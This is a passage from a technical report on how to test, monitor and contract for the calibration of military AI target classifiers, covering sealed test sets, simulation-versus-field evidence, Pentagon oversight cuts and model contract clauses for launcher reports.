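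Actual leakage may be much smaller than this worst case. After researchers had compared networks on the same ImageNet test images for years, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, ImageNet-V2. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the networks' ranking hardly changed, and Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder. However, they studied accuracy on tens of thousands of images, and it is much easier to fit a correction to 30 launcher reports.

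Fresh data removes the advantage a vendor gains from earlier results. The testers might replace a third of the sealed set each year and give the retired images to vendors for training, which would recover some of the expense. They should also run older frozen models on the new images. If those models do worse too, the new images are probably harder.

### NIST's face recognition tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, has long tested face recognition software in this way. Developers send it compiled programs that follow a common interface, so they don't have to reveal their source code. NIST runs the programs on its own computers, using photographs the developers do not receive, and publishes the results under each developer's name. In its ongoing test of programs that compare two photographs, a developer can submit a new version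 only once every four months.

The programs output a similarity score, which has no fixed meaning. NIST therefore finds the threshold at which each program wrongly matches two different people at a chosen rate, such as one comparison in a million. Buyers can then turn a score into an expected error rate, which is part of what calibration would provide.

The tests also show how misleading an average error rate can be. In a 2019 NIST report on demographic effects, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. At a fixed threshold, the rate of false matches often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100 between demographic groups. A buyer who knew only the overall rate would have badly underestimated the errors in some groups. Few vendors had a collection of photographs large and varied enough to measure these differences themselves.

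NIST's speaker recognition evaluations come closer to a calibration test. The software being tested compares two recordings and reports a likelihood ratio, which expresses how strongly they support the conclusion that the same person is speaking in both. NIST applies the threshold that would minimize a weighted error rate if those ratios were correct, then compares the resulting rate with the lowest that any threshold could have achieved. The difference is the increase due to miscalibration. The same calculation would work for a classifier's "launcher" label and an engagement threshold. The speaker tests are less secure, however, because participants have generally processed the recordings on their own computers.

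The face recognition tests draw on photographs that government agencies take of millions of people for visas and at borders, each labeled with the person's identity. Nobody has a similar archive of an adversary's launchers. NIST can also compare each photograph with many others to estimate very low false match rates, while each launcher adds only one independent case to a calibration test.

### The costs of a sealed set

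Images of foreign weapons and the capabilities of the sensors that took them are often classified. Testers then need cleared staff and secure rooms, and a vendor's engineers may be unable to examine the failures. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* notes that the agency's AI may move through networks at several levels of classification, and that testing tools must keep data isolated on each. Testers may therefore have to install and maintain the same tools several times.

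Errors in the true labels matter most at high confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 reports of "launcher, 0.99" and 990 are right. If analysts gave 2 percent of the objects the wrong label, the test will count only about 970 as right, and a perfectly calibrated classifier will appear to make three times as many errors as it should. Testers should recheck a random sample of the apparent successes as well as the 30 apparent errors, without showing analysts what the classifier reported. Rechecking only the apparent errors could only improve the vendor's score, because it would leave in place any wrong labels that happened to agree with the classifier.

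Test data also go out of date when armies repaint vehicles or add armour, or when an air force buys a new sensor. A classifier can remain calibrated on a five-year-old test set after it has become miscalibrated in the field. The manual requires a plan for monitoring changes in design or environment that might call for more testing, and the independent test set has to reflect those changes.

Vendors may resist handing over models that were expensive to develop. The manual tells testers to help obtain contractual access to trained parameters, training data and training methods. A sealed test requires only a compiled program and permission to run it and record its outputs. But without the training data, testers cannot check whether the vendor trained on images nearly identical to the test images.

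### Who is left to oversee the tests

The armed services' own agencies plan and carry out operational tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which issued the manual, oversees tests of major programs and reports on them to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by September 2025. The order also abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which one might expect to handle questions about testing AI.

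The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Remaining staff told the auditors they had to cover more programs, or programs outside their expertise. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, because a contractor managed the archive. They also lost secure workspace, which made classified work harder. A sealed calibration test requires enough staff with the right expertise, access to test data, and secure workspace. GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own archive of test data.

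DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, so staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. The small share of fast-track programs on the list is more worrying for AI buyers. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a quicker route for fielding new equipment. DOT&E staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing. If they did, a classifier could reach troops without DOT&E reviewing how the service had tested it.

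Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and described the changes as a way to improve "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". In a speech in November 2025, he argued for accepting more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations. This argument has some force, because a classifier may be obsolete by the time its test report arrives if the report takes a year. But once the sealed data exist, testing a new version on them is mostly automatic and should take little time. Collecting images and checking their labels takes far longer and requires experienced staff.

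CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do all the work the law requires, especially the annual report. The office did publish its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, sees the cuts as a signal for faster adoption of AI with less rigorous testing. So far the evidence shows an increased risk, but GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault that went unnoticed because of the cuts.

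The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for guidance on testing AI, is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled three of ten authorized posts for responsible AI by February 2026. The Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI at that time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. That report, published in October, recommends that the office address its staffing needs.

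### The withdrawal of public test reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, found the files still online on 17 August and archived copies. Readers needed a Defense Department access card to read them by the end of the month, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

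A Pentagon official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. Critics reply that the reports were already unclassified. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cited a law that requires an unclassified version with no distribution restrictions. They asked Hegseth to restore the reports and provide the analysis behind the removal and the staff cuts.

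The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for some calibration results. Publishing that a classifier is overconfident about trucks under camouflage nets would help an opponent design decoys. Other facts reveal much less, such as whether an independent test took place, how many separate vehicles it included and whether the classifier met its requirement. Publishing those would let outsiders judge the evidence without learning where the classifier fails.

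### A common evaluation system

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a shared system for testing AI, called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) describes the system as an evaluation harness (software that runs any vendor's model and scores its outputs in the same way) and a set of benchmarks designed for government work. The system must run on classified networks and on computers cut off from any network, and the method for developing benchmarks must address "gaming resistance".

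The harness could make sealed calibration tests much cheaper, because each program would no longer have to build its own. It would also suit frequent retesting, since the agencies want automated evaluation of new models and continuous monitoring. Some of the requirements, such as automated attacks using adversarial prompts, seem to be meant for language models. To test an image classifier's calibration, the harness would have to record every confidence score and keep separate results for each label.

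Proposals were due on 24 March, and no award seems to have been publicly announced. The benchmarks for military vehicles will need images that vendors have not seen, with labels that somebody has checked, no matter who builds the system.

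## Combining simulation, laboratory and field evidence

Even a government may have only a few images of an adversary's launcher to hold back for testing, while a simulator can produce thousands overnight. The simulated cases can make up for the missing real ones only to the extent that the two agree, and the main evidence of how closely they agree comes from the few real cases available.

Suppose a classifier reports "launcher, 0.95" for 1,000 simulated vehicles and for 20 real ones in a field test. In simulation 980 of the labels are right, and in the field 17 are. One way to combine the results is to count each simulated case as a fraction *a* of a real one. With a uniform prior, which treats every share correct as equally likely beforehand and acts like one extra right label and one extra wrong one, the estimated share correct is

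(1 + 17 + 980a) / (2 + 20 + 1,000a)

| Weight of a simulated case (a) | Estimated share correct | 95% range | Probability that at least 95% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (field data only) | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.95 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.97 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.98 | 57% |
| 1 (full pooling) | 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.98 | over 99.99% |

Depending on the choice of *a*, the same 1,020 cases can make the reported confidence of 0.95 look badly wrong or slightly too low. The simulated cases contain no information about what *a* should be.

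### Choosing the discount

Statisticians call this method a power prior, because it raises the likelihood of the outside data to a power between 0 and 1. They developed it largely for clinical trials that reuse patient data from earlier studies. *On the two-step hybrid design for augmenting randomized trials using real-world data* (2025) describes a version that sets the power to the value under which the new results are most probable.

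For the launcher example that value is about 0.0065, so the 1,000 simulated cases count as six or seven real ones, and the estimate is 0.86. But 20 field labels barely constrain the choice of power. A power of 0.1 would raise the estimate to 0.95, and the field result would be only about five times less probable. *WOW* (2025) tests a related method in computer experiments and reports less bias when old and new data conflict. Such a method can respond to a conflict only if there are enough new data to reveal it, though. If the classifier had been right in 19 of the 20 field cases, the field and the simulation would have seemed to agree, yet a classifier that is right only 80 percent of the time does at least that well in 7 percent of such tests.

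Borrowing can also make an acceptance test easier to pass. If a buyer requires the estimated share correct to be at least 0.95, then with field data alone the classifier must label all 20 cases correctly. With *a* = 0.1 it needs only 17, so a classifier that is right 85 percent of the time in the field passes 65 percent of tests instead of 4 percent.

*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) makes a fair comparison between a test that borrows data and one that doesn't but has the same false positive rate. Here, the matching test accepts 17 correct labels out of 20 and passes the same classifiers, so the simulated cases only lower the pass mark. That may be reasonable if the buyer has good grounds, from outside this test, to trust the simulator.

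### Learning the discount from other vehicles

Earlier comparisons of simulation and field results can supply those grounds. A hierarchical model treats the share of correct classifications in each setting as a draw from a common distribution and estimates from the data how much the settings differ. The more they differ, the less the model pools their results, from almost complete pooling to almost none.

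The US military has used such models for other purposes. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, used them to estimate the reliability of the Stryker family of armoured vehicles from developmental and operational tests of its variants. IDA (2013) notes that these models let the data determine the weights. IDA's *Improving Reliability Estimates* gives the variants' shared chassis as one reason for pooling the data.

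A simple version shows how much simulation can contribute. Suppose that the share correct in the field typically differs from the share correct in simulation by an amount τ, in either direction. Then even an unlimited number of simulated cases is worth only about p(1 − p)/τ² real ones, where p is the share correct in the field. With p = 0.85:

| Typical gap between simulation and field | Worth of all the simulated cases | Combined estimate |
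|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | about 320 real cases | 0.97 |
| 5 points | about 50 | 0.94 |
| 8 points | about 20 | 0.91 |
| 10 points | about 13 | 0.90 |

A discount of 0.02, which makes 1,000 simulated cases worth 20 real ones, therefore corresponds to a typical gap of 8 points. Simulating more cases would not change any row. The estimate is 0.91 here, not 0.90 as in the first table, because this calculation leaves out the uniform prior.

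To estimate the gap between simulation and field results, testers need vehicles for which they have both. If simulation overstated the share of correct classifications by 2, 5, 9, 12 and 14 percentage points for five types of vehicle, the typical (root-mean-square) gap would be about 9.5 points, although five values give only a rough figure. Laboratory measurements can help by separating the gap between simulation and laboratory from the gap between laboratory and field. To measure the first, testers can put a vehicle on a turntable, measure it by radar from known angles and simulate the same views. That comparison leaves out mud, nets and unfamiliar ground, so testers also need to compare laboratory and field results. If the typical gaps are 5 and 8 points and are unrelated, the total is √(5² + 8²), or about 9.4 points.

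The method assumes that the new vehicle is similar to the vehicles used to measure the gaps. This is doubtful for an adversary's launcher. Engineers can measure their own trucks in a workshop, but they may have to model the launcher from photographs, so its simulated images are likely to be less accurate. An opponent can also widen the gap with decoys or camouflage. In either case, the gap measured for trucks is not a sound basis for the launcher's discount, and the testers should report the field result separately.

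### Importance weighting

Sometimes simulation and the field differ only in their mix of cases. Testers can correct for this with importance weighting, which weights each test case by the share of such cases in the field divided by their share in the test. The earlier correction for prevalence is a special case of this method.

Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 simulated reports concern vehicles in the open and 50 concern vehicles under nets, that the classifier makes 10 errors in each group, and that half of such reports in the area of operations concern vehicles under nets. To match the field mix, each case in the open gets a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 and each case under nets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. The weighting lowers the share correct from 0.98 to 0.89, so in this example the different mix of vehicles in the open and under nets could alone explain much of the difference between simulation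 and field.

Unequal weights cost precision. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

which is 190 here, so the 1,000 weighted cases are worth about as much as 190 unweighted ones. Even that is too generous, because the labels under nets have both the highest weights and the highest error rate. The actual uncertainty matches that of about 117 cases. If only two simulated cases had nets, each would get a weight of 250 and the effective sample size would be 8. If none had nets, no weight could supply them.

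The weighting method assumes that the classifier is right equally often on simulated and real vehicles of the same kind. It can correct for too few camouflage nets in the test set, but not for simulated nets that look unrealistic. For a rare target, testers may have too few real cases to check this assumption, and they may not know the mix of vehicles in the field.

### Prediction-powered inference

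Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume that the cheap data are accurate. It measures their average error on a small set of true labels and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists who have many machine-made labels and few expert ones. With N cheap labels f, and n cases that have both a cheap label f and a true label y, the estimate is

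(1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − y)

The easier-to-obtain value can also come from a simulator. In the launcher example, testers could simulate each of the 20 field scenes as closely as possible, with the same vehicle, angle and ground. If the classifier is right on 19 of the 20 simulated scenes, simulation overstates the share correct by 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10, and the estimate is 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88.

Whether this improves on the field data depends on where the one simulated error falls:

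| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Field data alone | 0.85 | ±0.16 |
| Correction with twins; simulated error in a scene where the field label was also wrong | 0.88 | ±0.13 |
| Correction with twins; simulated error in a scene where the field label was right | 0.88 | ±0.19 |

Moving a single error turns a gain into a loss. The margins themselves are unreliable with so few cases, as the middle row shows, where the range extends above 1.

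*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on robot arms that pick up objects, using 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of additional simulated ones. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 percent when real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, by more than 20 percent at 0.59, and not at all at about −0.05. With up to 50,000 simulated trials, the paper's best method stopped improving after about 5,000, because disagreement between real and simulated scores in the 60 pairs limited further gains. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) builds its simulations from three-dimensional reconstructions of the real scene, which might raise the correlation.

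The correction is valid only if the paired cases are a random sample of the same population as the rest. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition, because their additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the 120 real ones. A launcher that nobody has tested in the field has no pairs, and its error may be quite different from the error measured on trucks.

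Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, examined PPI++, a refined version that gives the proxy labels less weight when they correlate poorly with the true ones. They showed that the guarantee from earlier work, that PPI++ never does worse than true labels alone, holds only for large samples. With few true labels, the estimated weight can be inaccurate. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between proxy and true labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 cases with true labels. They also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and compute the confidence interval tends to make the interval too narrow.

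Testers could also use the method on real detections, with a second program that judges whether each label is right, perhaps from another sensor. According to Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, the number of true labels needed falls by roughly the squared correlation between the cheap and true labels. Take a checking program that accepts 98 percent of right labels and rejects 70 percent of wrong ones. Their formulas give these savings:

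| Share of the classifier's labels that are right | Reduction in true labels needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 43% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

As errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the checker's rejections, so the method saves the least at very high confidence levels, where testers need the most cases.

### Pentagon rules for validating simulation

Before Pentagon testers rely on a simulation, they must validate it against the real world and accredit it, which means officially approving it for a given purpose. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to use live data to quantify the uncertainty in simulated results, a process it calls "predict, live test, refine". Accreditation covers only the intended use and the operating conditions for which testers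 have quantified that uncertainty.

In the launcher example, the simulation predicted that 98 percent of the labels would be right. If that were true in the field, only about one 20-case test in 140 would produce three or more errors. The simulation has therefore failed to predict this classifier's reliability, and the testers should find out why before they choose any discount. They could use the 20 field cases to improve the simulator, much as a 2004 National Academies report suggested feeding results from Stryker tests into simulations. But they would then need new field cases to validate the improved version.

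The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems (2025) recommends simulation for dangerous or complicated situations that live tests cannot cover. However, it says that existing methods cannot validate a simulation across regions that have no live data and where the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear, meaning that a small change in conditions can produce a large change in output. A neural network's response to an unfamiliar launcher under nets fits this description. The guidebook also warns that a simulation may omit features that people would consider irrelevant but the network uses, and the grass around the MSTAR vehicles was one such feature.

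The armed services had published no procedures or standards for validating machine-learning models when the guidebook appeared in February 2025. In December 2025, GAO found that Pentagon-wide policies for most weapons spending largely did not reflect leading practices in testing, which include using digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a system).

### A study of calibration in simulation and reality

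Few researchers have measured calibration on matching simulated and real images. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, did so for search-and-rescue robots, which is what "SAR" means in their title. The study, presented in August 2026, used photographs of a physical disaster arena and computer renderings of the same arena. It covered two models, one that classifies patches of terrain and one, YOLO, that outlines and labels objects and surfaces:

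| | Terrain classifier, simulated | Terrain classifier, real | YOLO, simulated | YOLO, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% | 54% | 98.5% |
| ECE | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| ECE after temperature scaling fitted in simulation | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.201 | 0.642 |

Simulation closely predicted the terrain classifier's real calibration error, which was 0.385 on simulated images and 0.403 on real ones. The small difference could be due to chance, because the patches came from only 52 simulated and 72 real images. A correction fitted in simulation also worked on real images.

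YOLO had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) in the real arena than in simulation, but the real-arena figure covers only a few easy areas. YOLO labelled 1 percent of the pixels there, compared with 6 percent in simulation. Temperature scaling was fitted to the simulated images, which called for sharply lower confidence. On the real images, it lowered confidence in labels that were nearly always right.

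Importance weighting would have been of little use in this study, because hardly any simulated image resembled a real one closely enough to stand in for it, although the arena was the same. A simple program could tell simulated images from real ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, using the average and spread of their colours.

The study covers only two models and one arena, so it can't establish how often simulation gives misleading estimates of calibration. It does show that a good simulation of the scene doesn't guarantee a good estimate. A developer may fit a correction on simulated images, but testers should treat it as provisional until they have checked it on real ones.

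### An assurance case for the launcher label

No formula combines all this evidence, because some of it concerns matters such as whether the tested software is the software in use. Evaluators can instead organize it in an assurance case, which *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. The framework comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it.

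For the running example, the claim might be that at least 95 percent of "launcher, 0.95" reports are right with a named sensor, in a named area and season. A sketch of the argument looks like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier in use is the one that testers examined | Matching cryptographic hashes | Strong |
| Enough of its reports are right in simulation | 980 of 1,000 | Strong, if the simulated scenes vary enough |
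| Its reports are right as often in the field as in simulation | 17 of 20 in the field | **Weakest step: the evidence contradicts it** |
| The test had the same mix of vehicles and decoys as the area of operations | Intelligence reports | Weak, since the opponent can change the mix |
| Someone will notice if these conditions change | Monitoring plan | Depends on regular checks with true labels |

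Another 10,000 simulated cases would strengthen only the simulation evidence, which is already strong. Even if all 20 field labels were right, the link between simulation and field would remain the weakest step, because that result would show only that at least 86 percent of reports are right. The program can either test more real vehicles or claim only that at least 65 percent of reports are right, which the present field data support.

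An assurance case adds no evidence and may make a weak argument look official. The framework also lets the developer choose the methods, so a team could satisfy it without measuring calibration. These are good reasons to have someone outside the program challenge each step. The format makes that easier because a reviewer can see that the whole claim depends on 20 field reports, a fact that a pooled estimate of 0.98 would hide.

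### Monitoring after fielding

Kapusta and colleagues argue that any declaration of assurance must depend on continued work to maintain it. The Department of Defense guidebook describes the usual approach to monitoring, which is to compare recent inputs with the training and test data. This comparison may require systems to record inputs and outputs that aren't needed for any single mission.

Such comparisons need no true labels, so a force can run them every day, but they detect changes in the images rather than errors in confidence. The first snowfall will trigger an alarm even if the classifier handles snow well, while a few convincing decoys may trigger none. Monitoring calibration requires true labels for randomly chosen reports, because operational records alone are biased.

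Suppose testers establish the truth about 30 "launcher, 0.95" reports each month and raise an alarm when they find five or more errors:

| True share correct | Chance of an alarm each month | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% | 64 months |
| 90% | 18% | 6 months |
| 85% | 48% | 2 months |

A classifier with twice the expected error rate would therefore stay in use for about half a year before triggering the alarm. Testers can shorten the wait by adding up errors over several months or by accepting more false alarms. If they can check only five reports a month, they will need six months to collect the evidence assumed here for one month, and an opponent may change tactics before then.

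Some events should reopen the case without waiting for an alarm. They rarely make all the evidence worthless:

| Event | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains, recalibrates or compresses the classifier | All earlier results for its confidences | The labelled images, for running the test again |
| The force installs a new sensor or changes its software | Results from the old sensor | The simulator's models of the vehicles |
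| Operations move to another region or season | Field results, and any weights based on the old mix | Laboratory measurements of the vehicles |
| The opponent introduces a new decoy or net | The estimated share of launcher reports that are right | Detection rates for uncovered launchers |
| Investigators confirm several errors at high confidence | The claim itself, until testers explain the errors | The other steps in the argument |

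The case also needs an expiry date, because slow changes may produce no such event and a lack of alarms means little if nobody has been checking. According to GAO, the defense secretary's November 2025 memorandum on buying weapons directs the department to reduce test oversight, so there may be fewer people to notice that old evidence no longer applies. With an expiry date, the claim lapses unless someone renews it. Testers could instead give last year's field results less weight, as a power prior does with simulated results, but they would again need evidence for how much less, and the most direct evidence would be a fresh sample of real reports.

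## Writing a calibration requirement into a defense contract

A vendor has no duty to keep its classifier calibrated, or to help the buyer check, unless the contract requires it. Pentagon policy contains little wording that contract drafters can copy.

### What official texts ask for

In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a guide to testing AI models that includes the question of whether a model's uncertainty is "properly calibrated". The guide sets no limit on calibration error, so each program has to decide how much is acceptable. In its discussion of classification metrics, the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers accuracy, precision, recall and scores that combine precision and recall, but not calibration. The metrics it covers count a wrong label as the same error whether the model's confidence was 0.96 or 0.9999.

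The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated. Here "confidence" means the assurance of the people who approve the weapon, not the number a classifier reports. The directive does not mention calibration, but a contract can build on two of its provisions. One makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy, and a limit on calibration error could be one of these thresholds. The other lists decoys among the causes of system failure, so a vendor can't easily blame the enemy alone when the classifier misidentifies a decoy.

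The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses how the update should treat the directive's definitions of autonomy. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished either task.

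The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) doesn't mention calibration either. But it orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" and makes them a primary criterion for buying AI, so the department is willing to make purchases depend on a measured property of a model.

Congress may add its own requirements. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind their target choices, and would require the Pentagon to track failures and near misses. These records would help check calibration only if they included the reported confidences.

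No public US solicitation or contract seems to set a limit on calibration error, though some of the many unpublished technical specifications may. The armed services are looking for classifiers that would need such a limit. The U.S. Army's *Request for Information (RFI): AI Based ATR (ABA) Technologies for Radar* asks vendors about AI that recognises targets in SAR images. The Department of Defense's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Techniques for Automated Target Recognition* seeks software for the Navy's mine-hunters that learns from small data sets. According to the guidebook, early documents like these can shape expectations before a formal program exists, so they are a good place to ask vendors what calibration evidence they could supply. These texts are all American, and British or NATO buyers may work from different rules.

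### How "ECE below 0.05" fails

Suppose a contract says only that "the classifier shall have an ECE below 0.05". The vendor tests its classifier on 1,000 detections. It labels 980 of them "truck", with a gap of 0.01 between confidence and the share correct. It labels the other 20 "launcher", with an average confidence of 0.97, and 12 of those are right. Even if the testers compute the gaps separately for each label, the expected calibration error is

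0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.37 = 0.017

The classifier passes easily, although 40 percent of its 20 launcher reports are wrong. If all 20 were wrong, the ECE would be 0.029 and the classifier would still pass.

The clause also lets the vendor choose the images, the bins and the version of the network, and the vendor can meet it by giving every detection the same confidence. Yet an honest vendor can fail, because chance alone can push a perfectly calibrated classifier's ECE above 0.05 in a small test. A vendor that changes the network a month after delivery can argue that it has already met the requirement.

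### A clause that a test could refute

A better clause names the reports that matter and the evidence that would settle the question. The one below is for the launcher example, and its numbers are illustrative:

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Population and prevalence | Vehicles of the types in Annex A, seen by the named sensor at depression angles of 20 to 60 degrees, in the listed regions and seasons. One vehicle in 20 is a launcher. |
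| Label and confidence range | Every report of "launcher" with a confidence of 0.95 or higher. |
| Measure | The share of these reports that are correct, and their average confidence minus that share, both at the stated prevalence. |
| Limits | At least 95 percent are correct, and the gap is no more than 0.03. |
| Launchers found | At least half of all launchers receive such a report. |
| Interval | The system meets a limit only if the whole of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval lies within it. |
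| Conditions | The system meets the limits separately in clear weather, in light cloud and under camouflage nets. |
| Deceptions | No more than 2.6 percent of each kind of decoy in Annex B receive such a report. |
| Sample | Government testers use vehicles that the contractor has not seen, and count each vehicle once. Annex C gives the number of reports and the errors allowed. |
| Too few cases | The result is "not demonstrated", and the buyer does not accept the system for uses that depend on these reports. |
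| Changes | After any change that could alter a reported confidence, the earlier version stays in use until the new one has passed the test. |
| Remedy | The contractor corrects a failing system at its own expense, and the buyer withholds the final payment until it passes. |

The clause needs both limits in the fourth row. If it limited only the gap, a vendor could report 0.95 for every launcher and pass with 92 percent correct. If it set only the 95 percent minimum, a vendor could report 0.999 every time and pass while making up to 50 times as many errors as it claimed. The requirement to find half the launchers keeps vendors from avoiding the clause by lowering nearly all confidences below 0.95.

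Stating the prevalence also divides responsibility between the vendor and the buyer. If launchers make up one vehicle in 100 instead of one in 20, a larger share of the launcher reports will be wrong, but the vendor has not broken the contract. The buyer has to correct the confidences or stop relying on them. The contract should therefore state who may correct them, and that the vendor is responsible only for the confidences it delivered.

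The decoy limit assumes one decoy per launcher and a classifier that finds only half the launchers, and it doesn't count errors on other vehicles. To confirm the limit, testers need 113 separate decoys without an error. If the buyer required the classifier to find 90 percent of launchers, the limit would be the 4.7 percent calculated earlier, and 62 decoys would be enough. But testers would then need 29 launchers without a miss to confirm the 90 percent, compared with five to confirm half. A buyer with many inflatable dummies and few images of real launchers should therefore require the classifier to find only half.

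A vendor can't fairly promise to resist deceptions that nobody has described, so the annex should name each kind of decoy. The testers should build their own examples of each kind and hide them from the vendor. They can also try unlisted deceptions and use the results to restrict how the force uses the classifier, but not to declare a breach of contract.

Vendors may propose a comparative clause instead, for example that the classifier will be "as well calibrated as a trained analyst". The guidebook advises against such comparisons because it is unclear whether they refer to the best analyst or the average one, and to peak performance or a typical day. The guidebook also expects programs to accept a shortfall in one requirement in exchange for a surplus in another if the mission can still succeed. A contract should exclude the launcher limits from such trades, because a longer detection range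 does not make a false launcher report less dangerous.

### Retesting after a change

Official policy on updates calls for both caution and speed, which can conflict. The directive requires testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, and a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones. It also requires tests of whether the algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. The January strategy calls for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. That deadline seems aimed at general-purpose models rather than specialised image classifiers, but a program manager may feel the same pressure to update quickly.

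Keeping the old version in service during the retest reconciles these demands fairly well, since a sealed test set makes retesting quick. If the old version has a known dangerous fault, the force can raise the engagement threshold or switch off automatic engagement until the new version passes.

The contract should specify which changes require repeating the full calibration test, rather than leaving that decision to the vendor. These include retraining, recalibration, compression, a new image-processing step, and a display change that rounds 0.996 up to 1.00. For smaller changes, testers can run both versions on a few thousand archived images and compare every output. If all the confidences are identical, as they should be after a change to the menus, the earlier result can stand. If any differ, the full test is required, even if the vendor considers the change minor.

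### Buyer's risk and vendor's risk

An acceptance test carries a buyer's risk, the chance of accepting a system that should fail, and a vendor's risk, the chance of rejecting one that should pass. Suppose the launcher reports with confidence of 0.95 or higher have an average confidence of 0.98. To keep both risks within their limits, the testers must show that at least 95 percent of those reports are correct. A perfectly calibrated system would be right 98 percent of the time.

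If the testers demand 59 correct reports out of 59, the buyer's risk is 5 percent. But the perfectly calibrated system passes only 30 percent of the time, because it usually makes at least one error in 59 reports. Testing more reports and allowing some errors keeps the buyer's risk at 5 percent and treats the vendor better:

| Reports tested | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if 95% are right | If 98% are right | If 99% are right |
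|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 55% | 87% |
| 208 | 5 | 5% | 76% | 98% |
| 311 | 9 | 5% | 90% | over 99% |

The vendor's risk matters to the buyer too. A company that expects a good product to fail the test 70 percent of the time will raise its price or not bid, and the force will go without a classifier it could have used.

Letting the vendor retake the test is a poor remedy. With five attempts at the 59-report test, each on fresh vehicles, the good system would pass 84 percent of the time, but a system that is right only 95 percent of the time would pass 22 percent of the time. The five attempts could also use 295 reports, almost as many as the single test in the last row, which the good system would pass more often and the 95 percent system less often.

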